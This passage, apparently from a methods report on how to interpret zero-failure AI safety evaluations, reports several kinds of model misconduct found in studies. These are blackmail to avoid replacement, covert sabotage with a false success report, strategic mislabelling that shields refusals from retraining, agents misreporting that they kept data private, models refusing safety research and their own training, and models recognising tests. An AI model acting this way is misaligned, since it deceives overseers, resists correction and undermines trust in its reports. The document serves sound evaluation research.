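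One seed per scenario gives the lowest bound, but if failures occurred, the team would have no repeated runs from which to estimate r and could not easily tell whether a failure was typical of its scenario. Writing and checking a good scenario takes far more work than running another seed, so a few seeds for each of many scenarios is a reasonable compromise.

The new scenarios must also differ enough from the old ones. In Qiu's study, problems made from the same mathematics template had a correlation of 0.74, while tasks from the same software project had a correlation of only about 0.04. If the office team made 100 scenarios by changing the names and dates in its original 20, it might gain little, and it should treat each original scenario and its variants as one group.

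Results from different scenarios can share a cause. Kaur points out that a model might recognise a test and adopt a single strategy for the whole test. Further runs would then mostly show the same strategy, whatever the scenario.

### What population each unit represents

An effective number of runs means little unless the team states what the independent units are and what they represent. Two recent studies are unusually careful to do so.

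Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, tested a program that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, must wait for a person or is forbidden. They generated 2,000 artificial cases from each of 30 seeds, and the program wrongly allowed none of the 60,000. They calculated confidence intervals using each seed's batch as one observation, to avoid "the fiction that all 60,000 cases are independent draws from a real deployment". The program's average accuracy was 98.9%, with an interval from 98.8% to 99.0%. This interval is about a third wider than the one from pooling all the cases, so the batches were fairly similar.

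The two ways of counting bound the chances of different events. Thirty clean batches give an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance that a new batch of 2,000 cases contains a wrongly allowed action. Treating the 60,000 cases as independent gives a bound of 0.005% for a single new case. Both bounds apply only to new cases from the same generator, whose answer key follows the rules the program was built to enforce. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the program on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, with answers from two human reviewers, accuracy was 80%. All the errors were on the cautious side, but the drop could not have been predicted from any interval calculated from the 30 seeds.

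Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a method for finding faulty components in a simulated decision-making system. They applied it to 20 components with no fault, and it raised no false alarms. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, the same bound as for 20 office scenarios with r at 1. They had decided beforehand to accept anything up to 20%.

Zhu and Chang also counted each component separately at each of three levels of demand. This gave 0 false alarms in 54 units and lowered the bound to 5.4%. They use this bound only as a description, because it assumes that the same component provides independent evidence at low and high demand. They also don't count the 3,456,000 simulated episodes in their main study as independent units, because each test case uses 2,400 of them.

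Even the bound of 13.9% applies only to the population of components that the sample represents. Zhu and Chang left out four of the system's 24 components because the system used them too rarely to provide enough data. The remaining 20 are a poor guide to rarely used components, and Zhu and Chang say that their bound does not cover new classes of component.

The office team also has to decide what population its 20 scenarios represent. If it drew them at random from a year of real requests, the broader failure rate is the rate over that year's requests. If it wrote them itself, the population is the other scenarios it might have written, which may not include the tasks a payroll clerk would think of first.

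## Failures that the test could not see or never gave a chance to occur

A run adds to the office team's failure count only if the assistant has an opportunity to do something unsafe, takes it, and the failure detector notices. The probability of a recorded failure is therefore a product:

P(recorded failure) = o × u × s

Here o is the probability that a run gives the assistant an opportunity to act unsafely, u is the probability that it does so when it has one, and s is the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it catches. The failure rate p is o × u. A count of zero is good news about the assistant only if u is low. The count could also be zero because the runs seldom gave the assistant a chance to fail (low o) or because the detector missed the failures (low s).

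### Dividing by the detector's sensitivity

Each run has a probability s × p of producing a recorded failure. If the 1,000 runs are independent, a clean count bounds this product at 0.299%. Dividing by s gives the bound on p itself:

| Sensitivity | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 0.60% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0 | none |

A detector can also raise false alarms. If its false-alarm rate is f, the recorded rate is s × p + f × (1 − p). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relation, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s to correct for imperfect medical tests. False alarms can only add to the count, so a count of zero still puts an upper bound on s × p.

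The team needs to get the sensitivity, s, from another source, because runs with no detected failures contain no information about it. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of a language-model judge that checked transaction agents, argues that a judge's report of no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human data. The judge in that study caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns. A sensitivity of 0.2 would raise the office team's bound to 1.5%, although the share of patterns caught is not quite the same as the share of failed runs caught.

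### Measuring sensitivity with planted failures

Researchers can measure sensitivity by planting failures and counting how many the detector finds. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital database. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a missing laboratory check, and gave them to three kinds of detector. These are the shares that each one caught:

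| Planted error | Copies | Benchmark's own grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of six language-model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight kinds of error | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader has the best overall sensitivity, but this depends on the mix of planted errors. If an agent's only fault were to skip laboratory checks, the grader would record zero failures however many runs it examined. Agents also make this mistake in unmodified runs. The rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In each, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. A team should therefore plant every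 kind of failure it worries about and report the sensitivity for each.

A study should also test its detector on correct runs, because a detector that flags every run catches every failure but can't tell failures from correct runs. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct records. When an error left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty copy no more often than the correct original.

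Catching every planted failure doesn't prove that a detector's sensitivity is 100%. The checker caught all 38 skipped checks, but a checker with a sensitivity of 92.4% would also catch all 38 5% of the time. If the office team plants 50 failures and its detector finds them all, the 95% lower bound on the detector's sensitivity is 94.2%.

Dividing one 95% bound by another gives two chances to be wrong, so the combined confidence could be as low as 90%. The team can calculate each bound at 97.5% instead. With 50 of 50 planted failures found, the bound on the failure rate is then 0.40%. With 40 of 50 found, it is 0.56%, whereas treating the detection rate of 0.8 as exact gives 0.37%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can become much less reliable as the judge gets worse.

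Planting more failures narrows this uncertainty, but the planted failures may not resemble those the assistant would commit. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes the same limit in a study that used one set of cases to calibrate a grader for another set. A larger calibration set would have narrowed the interval without showing that the two sets were alike. In the office study, 200 planted deletions in the main database would provide no evidence about deletions in the backup.

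### State checks, transcript graders and human reviewers

Fixed rules can catch violations that a language model overlooks. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on more than 2,000 runs by five models. The language-model grader read the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the rules. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules caught, and sometimes explained away what the agent had done. Given the services' own logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The comparison can't show how many violations the rules missed, because the 27 are the ones the rules caught.

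A *state check* compares the simulated world after the run with what it should contain. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), an agent must clear the YouTube history on a computer that also holds other browsing history. The state check tests whether the other entries are still there, regardless of what the agent reported. But a state check detects only changes its programmer anticipated, in the parts of the world that the simulator represents. It would miss an unauthorised look at a file, a skipped precaution that left the final state unchanged, or a harm that only physical instruments could detect.

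Detecting some failures requires interpretation. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks when tool calls, results or changes of state settle the matter, and a language-model judge when the verdict depends on the meaning of a request or action. Ghafouri's results support combining the two methods, since the rule-based checker and the majority of judges together caught 97% of the planted errors.

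Human reviewers can spot failures that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two experts independently classified 158 actions by agents that operate phones, and agreed on 86% of them. Even a perfect reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen office runs and found no failure could only put an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate. An automated detector with a sensitivity of 0.2 would give a tighter bound if it checked all 1,000 runs and found no failure, provided the team knew its sensitivity. Reviewers may therefore be more useful for measuring the detector's sensitivity than for replacing the detector.

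### Runs that offered no opportunity

Suppose the assistant had an unsafe option in only 120 of the 1,000 runs. In the other 880, it never came across a protected record. The bound on u, the failure rate per opportunity, is then:

1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%

If the detector catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate per opportunity rises from 2.5% to 3.1%. The bound of 0.3% per run still holds for new runs of the same simulation, in which about 12% would again offer an opportunity to fail. It doesn't hold for a company where protected records come up more often. If 60% of the company's tasks offered an unsafe option, the bound per task would be about 1.5%, even with a perfect detector.

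Counting opportunities for failure requires a written definition of an opportunity and a record of what happened in each run. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into simulated robot tasks and checked separately whether the fault took effect, whether the robot encountered the hazard, and whether it broke a safety rule. For example, a fault in the timing of a handover between two robot arms can't test a robot that stops before the handover. Tian and colleagues label such a run valid but not triggered. They call a test invalid, instead of counting the run as safe, if the records can't confirm that the fault took effect.

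They also judge task success separately from safety. In 82 valid runs, the robot completed its task despite a safety violation. Checking only task completion would have missed all of these violations.

### Agents that are harmless because they do nothing

An agent can avoid unsafe actions by failing at everything. Tang and colleagues tested eight phone agents at moments when the next tap could, for instance, approve a payment or grant a permission. They sorted each response into safe, unsafe, or no useful action:

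| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | No useful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

When each agent did something relevant, Gemini chose the safe action 86% of the time and AutoGLM 67%, yet AutoGLM looks slightly safer if only unsafe actions are counted. On a harder subset of 102 moments, AutoGLM took neither safe nor unsafe actions. Someone who reported only "zero unsafe actions in 102 trials" could claim an upper bound of 2.9% on the rate of unsafe actions, even though the agent never made a relevant choice.

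Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots from 200 cases, so the agents could not see the phone. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate at which the agents took no useful action rose from 35% to 77%. An agent that is harmless because it does nothing useful may stop being harmless as soon as a developer improves it.

Some responses in the third category may have been sensible actions that the answer key didn't list, so the category doesn't measure only incompetence. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had asked the user for help in 98 of 2,390 responses. Counting these as safe raised no agent's safe rate by more than 4.8 percentage points.

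Benchmarks score inaction in different ways. OSGuard counts a run as successful only if the agent completes the task and passes the safety checks. *BARC-Bench* (2026) reports safe completion, deferral to the user, and unsafe action separately. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) pairs each risky coding task with a harmless version. For example, the risky task might be to merge code that failed a check, and the harmless version to merge code that passed. An agent's safety score includes a risky task only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts. This prevents an agent from being scored as safe because it was unable to do the task, but it also excludes risky tasks where an agent that completed the harmless version three times out of four could still do damage.

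Separate counts are the most useful because readers can combine them to suit their purpose. Suppose the office assistant, in its 120 runs with an unsafe option, finished the task safely in 70, refused in 30 and stalled in 20. A company that accepts refusals can count 100 safe responses, which give a bound of 3.0% per opportunity. If its staff would rephrase each refused request until the assistant complied, only the 70 completed runs count, and the bound is 4.2%.

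### Crashed, timed-out and excluded runs

Failures can cause the crashes and timeouts that lead a team to discard a run. If the assistant deletes a file that the simulator needs, the simulator may crash before the detector runs. An assistant that keeps looking for ways around a missing permission may hit the time limit. Replacing these runs with new ones restores the total to 1,000 but leaves out the runs most likely to contain a failure.

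Researchers treat unresolved runs differently. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* excludes a run from the total if the judge found no violation but could not reach a verdict, and tracks how many runs remain. V³AST-Bench gives no safety credit when evidence is missing or the detector fails.

The safest approach to a zero-failure result is to calculate a worst case by counting every unresolved run as a failure. Suppose the office team started 1,010 runs, ten crashed, and it reported the other 1,000 as clean. The worst case is ten failures in 1,010 runs, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to 1.7%. Even one crashed run would raise it to 0.47%. The team may be able to improve on the worst case by reading the logs. If a log is complete up to the crash and shows no unsafe action, the team has reason to attribute the crash to the software, though the assistant also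 had less time to fail.

### The Singapore–Korea test of data leaks

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of agents that handle sensitive data in ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 scenarios with no attacker, such as processing refunds and welcoming new employees. Each institute built its own test system and ran each of three unnamed models ten times on every scenario, for 720 runs in total.

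Model B met every applicable safety criterion in all 60 runs of Singapore's six scenarios on Singapore's system, but it completed the task fully correctly in only 35. On Korea's system, it broke a safety criterion in one of 60 runs of the same scenarios. The two results are compatible, since 60 independent runs without a failure give an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate. The six scenarios designed in Korea were much harder for Model B, and only 33 of its 55 scored runs of them on Singapore's system were fully safe.

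Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never took the step that would have tested it. For example, an agent that sends no email can't leak a password in one. Depending on the model, scenarios and test system, this applied to between 0% and 19% of the criteria. The simulated user, also a language model, sometimes removed the opportunity for a failure. In one run, it said it would book the flight itself, which ended the task.

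The researchers excluded 17 runs that reached a length limit, eight of them from Model C on the Korean scenarios. Counting all eight as unsafe would lower Model C's share of fully safe runs from 37% to 32%, a modest change because failures were already common.

The agents' own accounts were unreliable. One agent handling a refund noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, included them in a message to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. Another claimed to have seen a flight payment confirmation that never appeared on the screen, and added two flights to a real calendar.

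The language-model judge read the agents' tool calls as well as their messages, and caught an email that promised an attachment but had none. It also gave credit for safety where there was nothing to test. One agent had to summarise software issues without revealing the sensitive data in them, but it read only the titles. The judge counted this as an effective protective measure, while the human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable".

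People checked a 10% sample of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. High agreement does not show that the judge catches most violations, because if agents violated 1% of the criteria, a judge that passed everything would still agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time.

### The UK search for research sabotage

Sabotage is harder to detect than a leaked password, because a saboteur's poor work can look like an honest mistake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage AI safety research. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each acted as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another model played the user and wrote the tool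 outputs. The tasks included generating training data and choosing monitors, and some were meant to change the behaviour of the model under test.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. A language-model grader flagged a small share of the runs, and human reviewers checked some of these and judged all the ones they checked to be false positives. In most, the model had a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice. The researchers think the models occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but they can't completely rule out sabotage.

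The researchers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so its sensitivity is unknown, and its finding no sabotage puts no numerical bound on the true rate. Testing it on planted examples would help, although sabotage written by a researcher may be easier to spot than a capable model's own.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also refused many of the tasks. They objected to research that would make models less likely to preserve themselves or report wrongdoing, to taking part in their own training, and to making broad changes without human approval. An open refusal is different from sabotage because the user knows the work hasn't been done. But when a model refuses, the test doesn't show how it would have done the work.

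Some refusals did not last. When working without a user, these two models often signalled that a task was complete before they had attempted it. They then received automatic messages to continue, and after two or three rounds they sometimes started the work. A team that stopped the test at the first refusal would not have seen this later behaviour.

Souly and colleagues give several reasons why they could have missed a real tendency to sabotage. They tried a limited set of research tasks, and the models could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. A model might also sabotage research only when highly confident of not being caught, or only after a trigger that the test never supplied. For such a model, o would be close to zero in every run, and running more seeds of the same scenarios would not raise it.

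## Choosing seeds, stopping points and scenarios after seeing results

The 0.3% bound depends on how the team obtained these 1,000 runs, even if the office assistant had plenty of opportunities to fail and the failure detector missed nothing. The calculation uses the chance that one batch, of a size fixed in advance, contains no failures. A team that can discard a batch, extend it or start again has more than one chance of a clean result, and the bound doesn't account for the extra chances.

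### Keeping the best batch

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 1%. A batch of 100 runs then has a 37% chance of being clean. If the team runs five batches, each with its own seeds, the chance that at least one is clean is:

1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The team can publish the failure-free batch with its 100 seeds, and anyone who reruns those seeds on deterministic software will get the same result.

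The published upper bound of 2.95% would be correct in this case, since the true rate is 1%, but the method would no longer be 95% reliable. If the true rate were just above 2.95%, a single batch would have no failures about 5% of the time, but at least one of five batches would have none about 23% of the time. To reduce the error rate to 5% again, the team would have to raise its bound to 4.5%.

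Reporting all 500 runs would give the team a tighter upper bound on the failure rate, but it could no longer report zero failures. At a rate of 1%, the team should expect about five failures, which would give an upper bound of 2.1%.

### Restarting the count

A team needs 299 clean runs to bound the failure rate below 1%. If it restarts its count after every failure, it will eventually get 299 clean runs in a row, unless the assistant fails every time. The average number of runs this takes is:

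((1 − p)⁻²⁹⁹ − 1) / p

| True failure rate | Average failures along the way | Average total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 2% | 419 | 21,000 |
| 3% | 9,020 | 300,000 |

If the simulation takes little compute, a team could do 21,000 runs, and it would then report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate of an assistant that fails 2% of the time.

Adding runs after each failure also makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a team makes 299 runs and sees one failure, so it continues to 473, which is enough to bound the failure rate below 1% with one failure. If it sees a second failure, it continues to 628, and after a third, to 773. Each total would be correct if the team had chosen it beforehand, but extending the test this way gives an assistant with a 1% failure rate about an 11% chance of passing, instead of the stated 5%.

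Watching the results as they come in does not by itself invalidate a bound on the failure rate. If the team commits to ending the count at the first failure, the number of clean runs before it gives a valid bound, however many there are. For example, an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of reaching 299 clean runs on its first attempt.

### Patching the agent and rerunning the seeds

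Suppose the assistant had deleted records without authorisation in ten of the 1,000 runs, each time in a different archive folder. The team adds an instruction that protects those ten folders, reruns the same 1,000 seeds and finds no failures. This is a *regression test*, which checks that known faults are fixed and that the patch hasn't broken anything else. It doesn't estimate the new failure rate, because the team wrote the patch after seeing the results from those seeds. With new seeds, the assistant may open other folders and could still delete records in almost 1% of runs.

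The patch may not have fixed even the known faults. If the assistant makes random choices and deletes a record in 20% of its attempts at one seed, it will pass a single rerun 80% of the time without any patch. The team would have to rerun that seed 14 times to bring the chance of an unpatched assistant passing every rerun below 5%.

To estimate the new failure rate, the team needs fresh seeds and must count only runs of the patched version. If those runs contain a failure and the team patches the assistant again, it needs another fresh set. Repeatedly patching and restarting the count can eventually produce a set with no failures by chance. If ten patches in a row have no effect and the true failure rate stays at 0.3%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten fresh sets of 1,000 runs has no failures.

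### Reporting only the clean failure types

The office team might look for 20 types of unsafe action, such as deleting records, disclosing them or sending unauthorised payments. If it finds none, the 0.3% bound applies to the rate of runs with any unsafe action. The rate for each type can't be higher than this overall rate, so the same bound covers every type, with no correction for the number of types.

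The situation is different if some types occurred and the team reports only those that did not. Suppose each of the 20 types has a true rate of 0.3% and they occur independently. Each type has a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 runs, so the chance that at least one is absent is 64%. A team that announces "no unauthorised payments in 1,000 runs" after seeing the counts has chosen the type because of its result. If the team wants 95% confidence that its bounds hold for all the types it might report as absent, it can divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which raises each bound to 0.6%.

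### Seed selection in machine learning

Machine learning researchers were discussing seed selection well before anyone tested language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a program ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the seed. They split the ten results into two groups of five and averaged each group. According to a standard statistical test, a gap this large between the averages should arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time, although the groups differed only in their seeds. They added that it was "not uncommon" for researchers to report only the best of several trials. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several known codebases included a search for the best seed.

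Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with each of 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap large enough to be mistaken for a publishable improvement. Picard suspects that most seed selection is unintentional. Researchers who keep adjusting a model and retain the version with the best score are also selecting partly for luck, and conferences then choose the most impressive of thousands of submissions. A safety team that keeps rewording its scenarios until the failures stop could likewise mistake luck for safety.

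Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 papers on language processing, including fixing a single seed for replicability. Bethard recommends tuning the training seed like any other setting, which makes sense because people who use the trained model also benefit from the chosen seed. Tuning a simulator's seed makes no sense, because a company can't ensure that its staff will have only the kinds of working day on which the assistant did well.

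Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found that reporting the best seed inflated the score on 92% of about 2,000 datasets. The effect vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, because chance affects scores less in larger samples. Larger batches lower a zero-failure bound, but they don't make it safe to choose among batches. If a team reports the best of five, its bound can still be wrong up to 23% of the time, whether each batch has 100 runs or 10,000.

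Safety results also vary enough between seeds that picking the most favourable seed for each request could make a model look safer than it is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and had another model label each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label changed across five seeds for 13% to 24% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because the grading model was inconsistent.

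Readers often can't tell whether researchers chose seeds, stopping points or scenarios after seeing results. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found that only two of 12 well-known benchmark papers fully disclosed the settings used to query the model, including the seed (or a statement that none was available) and the date of the run. The standard was strict, and a single auditor applied it. The audit also describes "silent subsetting", where researchers run only part of a benchmark, usually to save money, without saying so or explaining how they chose that part.

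*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which tests a method for stopping agents from exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, discloses that most of its pilot results come from a single seed.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

Developers can also fit a model to a test. The best-documented case involves Anthropic's test of *agentic misalignment*, its term for models deliberately choosing harmful actions in pursuit of a goal. In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model was told to serve American interests. It then read that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 samples.

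Anthropic designed the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. The 96% rate therefore does not estimate how often the model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work. A rate of zero can also depend on the prompt's wording. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle with the main prompt, but did so 12% of the time after a small addition to it.

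Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on this test, meaning it never resorts to blackmail. If Anthropic used 100 independent samples per model, as in 2025, a perfect score gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the blackmail rate in that scenario. How well the score predicts behavior in other situations depends on how Anthropic achieved it.

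In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of scenarios similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

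The only released models that Anthropic trained on these scenarios are Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Haiku 4.5 often said that it suspected a test, and Anthropic therefore withheld the full results of these tests from the model's system card (its report at release), which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Both the training and the suspicion make the perfect score weak evidence about Haiku 4.5.

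### Evidence that other training generalised

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training data that looked nothing like the test. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Training on 3 million tokens of this data improved results on the three tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the automated audit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the three tests.

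In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has used these methods on every released model since Opus 4.5, so those models' perfect scores are better evidence than Haiku 4.5's. But the test still had some influence on training, even when the model never saw anything like it, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and compared them by their test results. They also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests don't cover.

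### New failures in summer 2026

Researchers soon found such scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI company planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, a plan the agent under test had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In the run they describe in most detail, it replaced a file with zeros so that the procedure did nothing, then reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked it directly.

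Recent Claude models did not covertly sabotage this project, but they failed in another test. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge whether another model, which had refused on ethical grounds, had followed its instructions. They told the judges that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the figure fell to 3%.

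These results are compatible with a perfect score on the blackmail test, because clean runs of a blackmail scenario are not evidence about mislabelling. They show how little a developer can infer from one family of scenarios after it has become a target for improvement.

Selection also affects the new rates, because Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting the scenarios until they produced interesting failures, often while testing a few particular models. They warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would have made it fail. Ten of the 12 models showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs each, so the upper bound on each of those models' rates is 13.9% even in this one scenario.

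### Registered plans and held-out tests

To show that it didn't choose its runs after seeing the results, a team can *register* a plan by publishing a dated description of the study before the runs begin. The office team's plan would list the scenarios, the rule for generating seeds, the number of runs and the stopping rule. It would also specify what counts as an unsafe action, which version of the failure detector the team will use and how the team will count crashed runs.

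Wu and colleagues similarly registered their two measures of success for ERRAND, a study of how agents recheck old facts, and froze their method's settings before the full runs. Different parts of the study used three, five or eleven seeds, and a registered plan lets readers check whether researchers chose such numbers beforehand. *CleanScore* (2026), a study of how to detect models trained on leaked test questions, registered a follow-up that repeated four experiments with three more training seeds each. The researchers analysed all 12 new runs and reported them beside the originals. The main estimate moved by one percentage point.

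A team can depart from its plan to correct a mistake, provided it reports the change. Lynch and colleagues noticed that Opus 4.8 often reached its output limit before giving a label. They reran it with a higher limit and published both mislabelling rates, 50% before the change and 74% after.

Teams that expect to patch their agent should also hold back some seeds and scenarios. The office team could easily hold back seeds by freezing the assistant and then deriving the seeds from a number nobody knew at the time, such as a later lottery result. New scenarios take more work, and the team can use each one as an untouched test only once. After the team changes the assistant in response to a scenario's result, that scenario belongs with the ones used for development.

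### Complete records and confidence sequences

Publishing every run lets readers recalculate the results under different rules. Lynch and colleagues put all their transcripts online, including 240 from the sabotage scenario. For studies too large or sensitive for that, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) proposes a minimum reporting standard for tests of language models in software engineering. The standard includes the number of runs, how the researchers sampled them, a confidence interval for each main result, and the seeds if the provider reveals them. For a zero-failure result, researchers also need to report abandoned batches. If they number their runs from the first one, readers can see any gaps.

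A team that can't fix its stopping point in advance can use a *confidence sequence*. Ray and Thakkar (2026) explain in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* that an ordinary confidence interval is reliable only if the sample size was chosen before looking at the data. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every run, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true rate, so the team can stop after any run.

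One simple version considers each possible failure rate p in turn. It compares the probability of the data at that rate with the average probability over all rates from 0% to 100%, and rejects p as soon as the average is 20 times larger. If p is the true rate, this will ever happen in at most 5% of studies, however long they continue. After n clean runs the average is 1/(n + 1), so the upper bound is:

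1 − (0.05 / (n + 1))^(1/n)

For 1,000 runs without a failure, this gives a bound of 0.99%, more than three times the ordinary bound, but it remains valid if the team continues after a failure. The sequence must include every run from the start, so the bound is not valid if the team discards a bad batch and begins a new sequence.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

In January 2026, the US agency NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which ask evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, share details of the test and its data, and claim only what the evidence supports. In line with NIST's February guidance on statistical models, the office team should also say whether its bound applies to its 20 scenarios or to office tasks more widely.

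The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to run valid, reproducible evaluations and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with a random sample of inputs and outputs from the relevant evaluations. Random sampling prevents a company from showing only its best transcripts, but it is a poor way to find rare failures. If one run in 1,000 contains an unsafe action, a random sample of 20 transcripts will include no unsafe actions 98% of the time, so the AI Office would also need to know how many runs the company started and in how many it recorded a failure.

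## From a rate per run to the risk over a deployment

The office team's bound describes one run, but a company that adopts the assistant will give it thousands of tasks. If the assistant fails with probability p on each of m tasks, the company can expect m × p failures, and the chance of at least one is:

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

This formula holds only if tasks fail independently, a condition the expected number of failures doesn't depend on. If failures come in clusters, perhaps because one bad setting affects every user for a day, the expected total stays the same but the company is more likely to see no failures.

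### A million tasks after 1,000 clean runs

At the upper bound of 0.299%, the company has an even chance of a failure within its first 232 tasks, and it should expect about 3,000 failures in a million. Much lower rates would also fit the test result, with very different consequences:

| True failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean runs | Expected failures in a million tasks | Chance of none in a million tasks |
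|---|---|---|---|
| 0.299% | 5% | 2,991 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 | practically 0 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 | practically 0 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00001% | 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

An assistant with any of the last four rates would probably pass the test, but the expected number of failures ranges from 100 to 0.1. To keep the chance of any failure in a million tasks below 1%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 298 million runs without a failure.

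With a prior, the team can calculate the chance that the assistant will stay clean. Under a uniform prior, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean runs is:

P(next m clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, this probability is about a half, so after 1,000 clean runs there is only an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean. The chance that the next million will all be clean is about 0.1%. With the Jeffreys prior, those chances are 71% and about 3%.

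Suppose a team starts out 50% confident that the assistant never fails, and otherwise expects a failure rate of at most 0.1%. The team would calculate a 61% chance that the assistant completes a million tasks without a failure. Most of that figure comes from the starting belief. All these figures also assume that the company's tasks resemble the simulated ones.

### Per action, per run, per hour or per user

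Suppose a run of the office assistant contains 20 actions and takes ten minutes, and an employee gives it 1,250 tasks a year. The same upper bound then looks very different in different units:

| Unit | Chance of at least one failure, at the bound |
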